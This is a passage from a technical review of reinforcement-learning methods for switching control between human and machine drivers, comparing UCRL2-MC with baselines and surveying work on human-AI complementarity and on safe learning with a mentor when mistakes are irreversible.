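In the fleet test, ten cars have the same machine driver but different human drivers, whose noise parameters are drawn uniformly between 0 and 4. A human with a noise parameter near 0 almost always picks the lowest-penalty cell ahead. A human with a parameter of 4 picks a cell containing a car over clear road about 4% of the time, nearly 200 times as often as the human in the single-team test. The best switching policy can therefore differ considerably between cars.

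Each car drives for 5,000 episodes, and the cars share data about the road only under UCRL2-MC. UCRL2-MC ends with significantly lower total regret than UCRL2, with or without small penalties for human control and handovers. With the penalties, the plot's regret axis extends to about 60,000 for the fleet. If UCRL2 reached that total over the 50,000 drives, its average loss would be a little over 1 per drive.

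The single-team test helps explain this result. In that test, the two algorithms had similar regret even though UCRL2-MC modelled the drivers and the road separately, so the separation alone gained little. The fleet's advantage presumably comes from the shared data, as the theory predicts. Running ten copies of UCRL2-MC without sharing would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

All ten cars drive on roads generated with the same probabilities. The test doesn't cover cars whose road probabilities are similar but not identical, which is the case a manufacturer would most want to know about.

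### RiverSwim

In RiverSwim, a problem from Strehl and Littman, a swimmer moves along a chain of six states and can swim left with the current or right against it. Swimming left always works. Swimming right usually leaves the swimmer in the same place, sometimes moves it one state right and occasionally moves it one state left. The original version gives a reward of 5 at the left end and 10,000 at the right end. Finding the large reward takes a long sequence of attempts to swim right, so a learner that settles for the small one never discovers it. Strehl and Littman report that a simple learner that explores by occasionally choosing random actions fails to learn quickly in this problem.

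Balazadeh and colleagues turn the rewards into costs. Each step costs 0.995 in the leftmost state, 0 in the rightmost and 1 in between, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The 0.995 is 1 minus a reward of 0.005, the same reward that *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses for swimming downstream.

In the switching version of RiverSwim, each team has two agents. In every state, one swims right with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is drawn at random for each team. The control and switching costs are zero.

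These choices make the switching problem much simpler. Swimming right is the best action in every state (except that a swimmer with too few steps left to reach the right end could save 0.005 per step by staying at the left end), so the best switching policy leaves the agent who swims right more often in control for practically the whole episode. That agent alone has almost no regret, without any learning or exploration. The weaker swimmer offers no worthwhile advantage in any state, and there is no penalty for switching. RiverSwim therefore tests how fast the algorithm can learn about a river shared by several teams and pick the better swimmer in each team, but not whether it can divide a task between agents with different strengths.

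With 3 to 10 teams and 20,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC has roughly half the regret of UCRL2 or less. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated these experiments five times. With 100 teams and 10,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC again has much lower regret than UCRL2. The regret axis of that plot runs to about 200,000, or 0.2 per team per episode.

Two further experiments use a single team. In the first, one agent always swims right, the other always swims left, and the switching policy assigns control for one, two, three or four moves at a time. As the number of moves increases, the number of possible action sequences rises from 2 to 16, and the ratio of UCRL2-MC's regret to UCRL2's rises from about 1 to about 2. The increase is fairly small because the agents only use two of the 16 sequences, swimming right on every move or left on every move.

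The second experiment keeps two actions and increases the number of agents to ten, with their probabilities of swimming right spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ratio now falls to around a quarter for the largest teams, because UCRL2-MC uses the same estimates of the river for every agent.

### How strong a rival UCRL2 is

UCRL2 is the only other learning algorithm in these tests, so the results depend on how well it was set up. In the appendix to the paper, its confidence radius for agent $d$ in state $s$ is

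$$\sqrt{\frac{14|S|\ln\left(2t_k|S||D|/\delta\right)}{\max\{1,N_k(s,d)\}}},$$

writing $|D|$ for the number of choices, since UCRL2 chooses among agents here. This is a looser formula than the one UCRL2-MC uses for the environment, and in lane driving the difference is enormous. With 1,875 states and an error rate of 5%, UCRL2 could not exclude any distribution over next states until one driver had controlled the car in a single state about 158,000 times. The whole single-team run has only 200,000 steps, spread over many states. Taken literally, the formula would leave every distribution plausible from the first episode to the last, so UCRL2 would never revise its plan and its regret would be linear.

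The published regret is sublinear, so the experiments must have used narrower confidence sets than the appendix describes, or counted fewer possible next states. UCRL2-MC has the same discrepancy to a lesser degree. Under its formula, it would need about 700 trials of an action in a state before it could exclude anything, but the run provides an average of 36. Such adjustments are common and sensible, but the comparison between the two algorithms depends on how large they were for each.

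RiverSwim has only six states, so both formulas could work as printed. But by the end of 20,000 episodes, UCRL2 would need about eight times as many observations as UCRL2-MC to get the same radius for its estimates of the next state. Part of UCRL2-MC's lead may come from this difference. With three teams, the ratio of the regret bounds is 1.15, slightly in UCRL2's favour, yet UCRL2-MC's measured regret was far lower.

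*A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) keeps UCBVI's structure but uses tighter formulas to reduce the bonuses that encourage it to explore. This change alone cut regret by nearly half on a RiverSwim task with five states and ten steps.

UCRL2 was also a weak baseline by the standards of 2022. On RiverSwim, *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) reported a total regret over 10,000 steps of about 69 for posterior sampling and 1,260 for UCRL2. UCRL3, from *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, also clearly outperformed UCRL2 on the six-state version. In a later driving simulation where the machine could also be trained, Straitouri and colleagues found that an extension of the switching algorithm did worse than their own method.

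If posterior sampling kept its advantage in switching problems, it could beat UCRL2-MC for a single car, where UCRL2-MC only matches UCRL2. For a fleet, the outcome is harder to predict because UCRL2-MC uses data shared across the cars. The strongest method may combine the two, using posterior sampling with one shared posterior for the road and a separate one for each driver. The 2-layer model does not rule this out.

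## When switching beats the human alone and the machine alone

The lane-driving simulation was designed so that the best division of the driving would beat either driver alone. Other teams may have nothing to gain from switching. For a planner who knows all the probabilities, the best switching policy is guaranteed only to do at least as well as either agent alone, whatever the team.

In the model of Balazadeh and colleagues, "always the human" and "always the machine" are themselves switching policies, and the best policy in a set can't cost more than any other policy in it. Let $V^M_t(s)$ be the machine's solo baseline, meaning the expected cost from step $t$ to the end if the machine already has control and keeps it, and let $V^H_t(s)$ be the same for the human. Then

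$$V_t(s,d) \;\le\; \min\left\{\, c_x(M,d) + V^M_t(s),\;\; c_x(H,d) + V^H_t(s) \,\right\}.$$

In the clear and busy traffic example, the best policy has a cost of 5 when traffic is busy, three steps remain and the machine is driving. If a human were already driving, the cost would be only 3. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because switching from the machine to the human adds a cost of 2.

The guarantee also concerns total cost, not safety. Suppose a handover in the same example costs 4. If traffic is busy at the last step and the machine is driving, the best policy keeps the machine in control at an environment cost of 4, because switching to the human would cost 5. "Always the human" has a higher total cost but never follows too closely.

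### When lending control pays

Suppose the machine has control at the start and is the better solo agent, counting any initial handover. A switching policy then beats both agents if it improves on the machine. The simplest way to do this is to give the human control once. The machine acts until the task reaches some state $s$ at step $t$, the human acts until a *stopping time* $\sigma$, and the machine acts for the rest of the episode. A stopping time is any rule for ending the human's turn that depends only on what has happened so far, such as "when traffic clears".

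Leaving out the two switches, the loan saves

$$G = V^M_t(s) - \mathbb{E}_H\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{\sigma-1}\big(c_e(s_\tau,a_\tau) + c_c(H)\big) + V^M_\sigma(s_\sigma)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_H$ is the average when the human chooses the actions during the loan. The first term is what the machine would have cost. The sum is what the human costs, including the control cost, and $V^M_\sigma(s_\sigma)$ is what the machine will cost from the state in which the human hands the task back. The loan pays if

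$$G > c_x(H,M) + c_x(M,H).$$

If the machine alone would reach $s$ at step $t$ with probability $q$, lending the human control there lowers the expected cost of an episode by at least $q$ times the difference between the two sides of the condition. The best switching policy therefore beats both agents whenever $q$ is positive. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because only one switch is needed if the human keeps control until the end of the episode. If the human is the better solo agent, the same argument works with $H$ and $M$ swapped.

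In an invented example, a car is stuck behind a tractor with ten steps to go. Each step behind the tractor costs 1 in lost time. The machine never overtakes, but it drives perfectly on the open road, at no cost. The human overtakes in one step but then drives carelessly, at a cost of 2 per step. Having either driver in control adds no cost, but each switch costs 2. The machine alone costs 10, and the human alone costs 19 even without counting the initial switch to the human. Giving the human control for only the first step costs 1 for that step, 4 for the two switches and nothing afterwards, for a total of 5.

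The human in this example never has a lower cost than the machine, either at a single step or over the rest of the drive. In a one-off task, such a human would be no help. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a proof by Donahue and colleagues that a human and an algorithm together can't beat the better of the two if one is at least as good as the other in every kind of case, or if their error rates are the same in every kind of case. The proof doesn't apply to tasks with many steps, because the human's action can put the machine in a better position.

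### Why being better in some states is not enough

The saving $G$ is also a sum over the steps of the loan. Let $A_\tau(s)$ be the saving, before switching costs, from giving the human a single step in state $s$ and the machine all the later ones. Adding these up makes the intermediate values of $V^M$ cancel, which leaves

$$G = \mathbb{E}_H\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{\sigma-1} A_\tau(s_\tau)\right].$$

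If the human saves at most 3 per step and the two switches together cost 4, a period of human control must therefore last more than $4/3$ steps on average to reduce the total cost. In the traffic example, the human saves 3 at every busy step. If busy spells never lasted longer than one step, switching to the human for one would still raise the total cost, except at the end of the episode, when there is no need to switch back.

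A human can drive well and still hand control back to the machine in a bad situation. Suppose the human takes a shortcut that lowers the cost by 3 while they are driving but leads to a road where the machine's expected cost is 5 higher. Giving the human control then raises the total expected cost by 2, even with no switching cost. A rule that compares the two drivers only over the period of human control would leave out the machine's higher cost afterward.

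If the human drives much better than the machine in snow, giving the human control in snow is worthwhile even if it snows on only one drive in a hundred, and a planner that knows all the probabilities should do it. But the average gain per drive is only a hundredth of the gain on a snowy drive, which matters a great deal to a learner that has to learn the probabilities.

The condition on loans is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose a gate opens only after the moves right, left and right in a row, the machine always moves left, and the human always moves right. No single loan opens the gate, so none helps, but two one-step loans do open it. The backward recursion finds such plans because it accounts for every possible later switch.

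### The traffic example again

From clear traffic with the machine driving and three steps left, the costs found earlier were 0.67 for the best switching policy and 1.12 for the machine alone. The human alone would cost 3, or 5 with the handover. The gain over the better solo agent is therefore 0.45, and it comes from two cases:

- With probability 0.10, traffic turns busy at the second step. Over the last two steps, the machine would cost 7.6 and the human costs 2, so handing over saves 5.6 before the switching cost.
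- With probability 0.09, traffic turns busy only at the last step, and handing over saves 3.

With a switching cost of 2, the gain is $0.10 \times 3.6 + 0.09 \times 1 = 0.45$. The table shows results for other switching costs.

| Cost of each switch | Best switching policy | Machine alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
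| 5 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| 5.6 or more | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0 |

At a cost of 3, handing over at the last step no longer helps. At 5.6, handing over at the second step doesn't help either, and the best switching policy is to always use the machine, even though the human's advantage in busy traffic hasn't changed.

Starting from busy traffic with the machine in control, the best policy costs 5, the same as handing over to the human immediately and never handing back. Once the human is in control, switching therefore gains nothing over the human alone, because the episode is too short for handing back to reduce the cost. With four steps left, handing back reduces the cost slightly, from 6 to 5.97.

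Switching helps much more in longer episodes. Over twelve steps that start in clear traffic with the machine driving, the cost is 14.7 for the machine alone, 14 for the human alone (including the handover), and 5.8 for the best switching policy. An episode this long has enough busy steps to give the machine a high cost and enough clear steps to do the same for the human.

### How long learning takes to pay for itself

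A learner doesn't get this saving from the start. Suppose the best switching policy saves $g$ per episode over the better solo agent, and the learner's regret after $K$ episodes is $C\sqrt{K}$. Compared with leaving the better agent in control throughout, the learner has gained

$$gK - C\sqrt{K}.$$

This is negative until the break-even point, $K = (C/g)^2$. With the gain of 0.45 from the traffic example and an assumed $C$ of 45, the learner breaks even after 10,000 episodes. It is furthest behind after 2,500 episodes, when its total cost is 1,125 higher than the machine's would have been. After 40,000 episodes, it has achieved half of the possible saving.

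Small gains take disproportionately long to offset the regret. If the switching cost were 5 instead of 2, $g$ would fall to 0.06, and with the same $C$ the break-even point would move to about 560,000 episodes. For the same reason, a gain that appears on one drive in a hundred takes 10,000 times as many drives to offset the same regret as an equal gain on every drive.

In a regret plot, break-even is the point where the learner's curve crosses the straight line of the better solo agent. For the lane-driving task, the proven bound gives a $C$ of about 1.1 million in the original cost units, even without its constants and logarithms. The worse driver's regret is roughly 4 per episode, and the better driver's is no higher, so the bound guarantees break-even only after more than 70 billion episodes. In the simulation, regret grew far more slowly than the bound.

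A manufacturer that expects only a few hundred drives per customer may do better to aim just to match the better driver, which is an easier benchmark. The choice depends on $g$, which nobody knows before learning starts.

### Following whichever agent would do better alone

A planner can improve on both agents without working out the best switching policy. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, study a learner with access to several imperfect policies, such as a simple controller and a human driver. Under their *max-following* rule, the learner compares how well each policy would do if it ran alone from the current state to the end, follows the best one for a single step, and then compares again. They prove that following this rule does at least as well as every individual policy in every state.

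Suppose the machine has the better solo value in the current state, so the rule follows it for one step. In the next state, the rule either stays with the machine or switches to a policy with a better solo value. Switching is therefore never worse than leaving the machine in control, and repeating this argument to the end of the episode proves the result.

In one of their examples, one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. Each earns a reward of 1/2 alone. Switching once earns 3/4 and switching twice earns 1, which is the maximum. Their model has no switching costs. If each switch reduced the reward by more than 1/4, both switching plans would earn less than either policy alone.

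The guarantee still holds with switching costs if the rule includes them in the comparison. The planner can apply the theorem to the augmented MDP, where the state includes who was last in control. "Always the human" is a policy in this MDP, and its value includes the cost of the handover if the machine was last in control. The resulting rule hands over when $V^M_t(s) - V^H_t(s) > c_x(H,M)$. It has the same form as the best switching rule, but it compares solo baselines, which are computed as if whoever gets control now will keep it for good.

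This assumption can eliminate the entire gain from switching. In the twelve-step traffic example, the human alone has a slightly lower total cost than the machine alone, so the rule gives control to the human at the first step, in clear traffic. It never switches back because, under the assumption, the machine would then have to drive through all the later busy spells. The total cost is 14, the same as for the human alone, compared with 5.8 for the best policy. In the tractor example, the rule never gives control to the human because the machine has the better solo baseline everywhere.

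Cheng and colleagues point out this second kind of failure for the case where one policy is better than the others in every state. Their remedy is to look one step ahead and pick the best action, even if none of the policies would take it. A switching policy can't choose such an action, because it only chooses who acts.

*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) shows that the results of max-following vary widely. In one small example, two policies each earn at most 2 in total, however long the episode lasts, while max-following earns 1 at every step. In another, max-following earns almost nothing, while the best policy earns nearly 1 per step.

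When the solo values are only estimates, a tiny error in the first state can make the rule choose wrongly and lose nearly all the reward that exact values would have earned. But if the errors are small, even the worst policy the rule could produce is nearly as good as the best single policy. Estimation errors can therefore reduce the gain from combining agents much more than they weaken the guarantee of matching the better one.

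Their algorithm learns the rule one step at a time. It estimates how much reward each policy would earn on its own from the starting states, uses the estimates to choose which one to follow at the first step, and runs that choice to see which states come next. It then repeats the process for each later step. They tested a simplified version on a simulated robot arm that had learned two related tasks, such as putting a box in a bin and pushing a plate, and had to do a third, such as pushing the box. The combined policy was at least as good as the better of the two original policies in every case. It sometimes completed a task that neither could, and sometimes earned more reward without completing the task.

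### Intervention by an imperfect teacher

Some methods protect only one of the two baselines. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) considers a fixed teacher that can take control from a student who is still learning. Earlier methods let the teacher step in whenever the student's action was unlikely under the teacher's policy. Xue and colleagues prove that under this rule, the pair can outperform the teacher by at most a certain margin. For example, if a cautious teacher always stays behind a slow car, the student never gets to overtake.

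Their own rule lets the teacher step in only if

$$V^{T}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{student}}\big[Q^{T}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon,$$

where $V^T(s)$ is the teacher's solo value and $Q^T(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and leaving the rest to the teacher. (These are rewards, so higher is better.) The left side is the loss from letting the student act once. With the teacher in the machine's place and the student in the human's, it is the saving $A_\tau(s)$ with the sign reversed. The student may overtake if overtaking looks good enough, even though the teacher would never do it.

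With this rule, the pair's total reward is at least the teacher's minus $(1-\beta)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, and $\beta$ measures how often the teacher intervenes, giving more weight to states where the two disagree. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the pair's total reward is at most 5 below the teacher's. The bound doesn't rule out the pair doing worse than the student alone, which matters if the student becomes the better driver.

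In a driving simulator, Xue and colleagues trained students on 100 traffic scenes with good, mediocre and poor teachers, and tested them on 50 new scenes. Their students reached similar performance with all three teachers, while two earlier methods did much worse with the weaker teachers. The teacher's interventions also became rare soon after training began. All the teachers were computer policies, so the experiment could not test whether handovers strain a human's attention.

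### What experiments with people have found

The evidence from real people looks much less favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), and 0.64 better than humans alone.

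The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the humans were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that ran the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
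| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

This is consistent with the guarantee that the best rule is never worse than either agent, because people rarely use the best rule. Participants asked to spot fake reviews could have scored 73% by accepting every answer from the AI, but they scored four points lower because they relied on their own judgement in the wrong cases. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly measure how well people use the AI's advice.

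In learned switching, an algorithm decides who acts, and the agent in control acts alone. The human considers every case in an advice experiment, so the AI doesn't reduce human control, which is one of the main benefits of switching. Advice experiments also usually leave out the effect of one decision on the next and any penalty for handing over control, as supervised learning to defer does.

The closest match in the meta-analysis is three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. The human-AI teams beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

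A lack of feedback may explain some of the poor results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study had 30 trials and no practice. Teams with feedback did better than teams without it by an estimated 0.34 standard deviations, though the interval around that estimate just includes zero and no study had varied feedback experimentally. If the effect is real, it is encouraging for switching algorithms, which get feedback at every step, although UCRL2-MC would learn almost nothing from 30 trials.

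More recent experiments include tasks with many linked steps. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed the stock of a product over many periods. Unsold stock carried over, and orders could arrive late or not at all. On a normalised profit scale, an AI agent alone scored 0.482. People who saw its recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534, and people who saw only the output of a standard ordering formula scored 0.466. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

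In another arrangement, closer to shared control, the AI placed the orders and the human could give it strategic guidance every four periods. This scored 0.464, slightly below the AI alone. Human judgement evidently helped more when people could correct individual orders, for instance after the AI had failed to notice a lost shipment. Unlike a fixed schedule, a switching policy can bring the human in at the moment something goes wrong, provided its state includes the warning signs.

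In the largest of these studies, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent ranked the possible actions, and supported players could choose only from those near the top. One parameter sets how many actions remain. At one extreme the AI makes every choice, and at the other the player can choose any action, so the best setting is at least as good as either alone, by the same reasoning as for switching policies. A learning algorithm searches for that setting. Supported players did about 30% better than unsupported ones and over 2% better than the AI alone.

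The older experiments usually found a loss in this situation. In this study, players couldn't choose actions the AI rated badly, but they could still use what they saw on the screen to choose among the good ones. The gain over the AI was small, however, and the player had to act at every step. A human control cost above about 2% of the AI's score would have cancelled the gain.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) comes closer to dividing the work between human and machine. Its system, CoMatch, assigns some patients to appointment slots and leaves the rest to a person. CoMatch is designed to do at least as well as the better of the two alone, using data from a study with 800 participants. But each matching task is separate, so the system doesn't have to account for the state one agent will leave for the other.

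None of these experiments switches control back and forth over a linked series of decisions with a penalty for each handover. They show that human-AI teams can beat a stronger AI when the system limits or directs the human's part, but not how large $g$ would be for a real driver and car, or whether it would outweigh the losses incurred while learning.

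## Learning when mistakes cannot be undone

The break-even calculations for learned switching assume that later savings can make up for early losses. That makes sense only if every episode starts afresh. In the lane-driving simulation, a collision has a cost of 10 and the next episode begins with an undamaged car, but a real collision can end the driving permanently. An optimistic learner such as UCRL2-MC is badly suited to this danger because it learns about an agent by giving it control.

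### A failure state with no way out

Suppose a car is either working or broken. Driving a working car carefully costs 0.2 per step for lost time and keeps it working. Driving it fast has no immediate cost but breaks it, and every later step then costs 1. The broken state is *absorbing*, meaning that no action leads out of it. One of the two available drivers always drives carefully and the other always drives fast.

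The learner knows the costs but not the drivers' habits or the effect of fast driving. If it tries the fast driver first, the car breaks at once. If it tries the careful driver first, it eventually finds that this driver costs 0.2 per step, but as far as it knows, the other might cost nothing. An optimistic learner then switches to the fast driver and the car breaks, as it will for any learner that tries both drivers.

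Over a million steps, breaking the car near the start leads to a total cost about 800,000 higher than careful driving. If the task restarted every ten steps with a repaired car, each breakdown would incur a cost of at most 9. Even then, at an error rate of 5%, UCRL2-MC would have to break the car at least 23 times before its confidence set ruled out that fast driving was perfectly safe.

A learner that never tries the fast driver avoids this, but it loses 0.2 per step forever if fast driving is harmless. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a symmetrical version of the problem. In one environment, one action earns a reward of 1 per step and the other leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. A learner with no prior knowledge can't tell which environment it is in, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least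 one of them.

Most regret bounds rule out such traps by assuming that the learner can either restart or find a way back from every state. Kosoy points out that the algorithms behind these bounds, when designed for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so any event that it remains able to cause eventually happens. With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot earn near-perfect rewards for ever. It doesn't apply to an agent that can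 rule out some environments in advance, which a person who knows the dangers can help it to do.

### Asking before acting

People can help a learner before or after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm might push an object out of its reach, and the learner can then ask a person to reset the scene. A reset can fix a misplaced object but not a fatal crash, which someone has to prevent.

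In Kosoy's model, the learner can *delegate* a step to an advisor, who acts in its place. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor's behavior. It samples one and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action. If not, it delegates. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action that passes the check is safe. For a learner with a planning horizon of roughly $H$ steps, regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations grows like $H^{1/4}$. With $H = 10{,}000$ and constants left out, these rates give a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations.

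A finite list of hypotheses is a poor fit for a road where the same scene never appears twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a human *mentor*, whose action it then takes. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

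$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus the agent's.

The product is a much stricter test than average performance. A car with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step looks safe on average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

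To use those answers elsewhere, the agent relies on *local generalization*. If the mentor's action in one situation is safe, the same action must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L_g\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $L_g$ is a constant that the agent does not need to know. For example, if the mentor brakes for a cyclist 20 metres ahead, braking at 21 metres should carry almost the same risk as whatever the mentor would do there. The agent only has to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

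This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. If there are far more sections than requests, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

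They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Under standard technical versions of this condition, their algorithm's regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of requests grows more slowly than $T$.

### Earning a high reward without restarts

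An agent that only avoids catastrophe could still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to MDPs in which some transitions are irreversible and the agent is never reset. Regret is the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and act for $T$ steps. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore loses reward at every remaining step. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities.

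For a choice of two actions, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy the mentor might have, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for a similar state in which it once asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within a distance of $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, it asks again and does what the mentor would do.
3. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.
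4. At random steps, with probability $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, it also asks what the mentor would do, and reduces the weight of policies that predicted wrongly.

Both the regret and the number of requests are at most of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the task. Both are therefore sublinear, so over longer runs the agent needs help at a smaller and smaller share of steps.

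An example with one dimension, a million steps and all constants set to 1 shows where the bound comes from. The random requests limit the number of wrong proposals to about 32. The search for similar states limits the damage from each, because a wrong action that was right in a state 0.001 away changes the next-state probabilities by at most 0.001. Over the whole run, the agent therefore has at most a 3.2% chance of leaving the mentor's path because of a mistake. It could then lose up to 1 at every step, or a million in total, so the expected loss is at most about 32,000.

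The agent needs the value of $T$ to set these thresholds. A longer run requires a closer match before the agent acts alone, so the agent's total risk can fall as the run gets longer.

The bounds worsen quickly as $n$ rises. With ten dimensions, which is few for a traffic scene, the random requests alone take up 53% of a million steps. Reducing that share to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has such a detector. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

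### How this differs from switching between two unknown agents

| | Learned switching | Learning from a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The best switching policy | The mentor acting alone |
| Human's policy | Unknown fixed probabilities for each action | An unknown fixed rule from a known class |
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many, with a measure of distance |
| Price of human control | Control and switching costs | None, but requests are counted |
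| Restarts | After every $L$ steps | None |
| Growth of regret | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The mentor is an easier benchmark than the best switching policy. In the tractor example, the human alone has a cost of 19 and the best switching policy has a cost of 5, so a learner could match the human and still have almost four times the cost of the best policy.

The mentor model has an advantage when the human is worth copying. In the clear and busy traffic example, the machine cannot learn to leave a gap under any switching policy, so the human will always have to drive in busy traffic. If the machine instead learned from the human as a mentor, it could copy this habit and eventually drive alone.

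The mentor bound is numerically weaker than the one in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, but it applies to runs where one disaster could ruin everything afterward.

Plaut and colleagues treat regret and requests as separate objectives because they see no clear way to choose the trade-off between them. If a designer set a fixed penalty per request and added it to the regret, the total would still grow more slowly than $T$, since both bounds have the same exponent. The timing of the requests would still be a problem, because many of them come at random, isolated steps, which a switching cost is meant to discourage.

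### How safe the mentor has to be

An obvious objection to relying on a human mentor is that nobody drives safely everywhere. The formal results in both papers by Plaut and colleagues don't require a safe mentor, because they measure regret against whatever the mentor would have done. But an agent that matched a dangerous mentor would still be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues reply that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that their bounds include rates, so even with a mentor who will eventually fail, one can calculate how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

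The reply is reasonable for a short operation with an expert surgeon on hand. It is weaker for driving, because any constant risk accumulates over many steps. A driver with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million. By then the guarantee on the product is uninformative, since even an agent certain to crash would have a regret of only 1 in 22,000.

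A companion theorem in *Avoiding Catastrophe* still applies in this case. It adds up the risk at each step instead of multiplying the chances of survival. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, so the agent may crash, but rarely because it was still learning.

Kosoy instead assumes an advisor who never enters a trap but can otherwise be close to incompetent, as long as they have some minimum chance of taking the best action in every state. The learner then approaches the best possible performance instead of the advisor's. This result suits a cautious but unskilled supervisor, while Plaut and colleagues' suits a skilled one who is occasionally wrong.

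*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that plans for bad possibilities instead of good ones. It at least matches its mentor's performance and, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, avoids causing events of a kind that has never happened before. The designer doesn't have to list the bad events in advance. But computing the agent is practical only when its set of possible world models is very simple.

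### When there is no mentor

Two later papers don't need a mentor, but they assume other knowledge. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives learning methods for tasks where the learner can end up permanently in a better or worse group of states. The designer has to supply a graph of which states can follow each state and action, but not the probabilities of those transitions. For the breakable car, the graph would show that no action leads out of the broken state.

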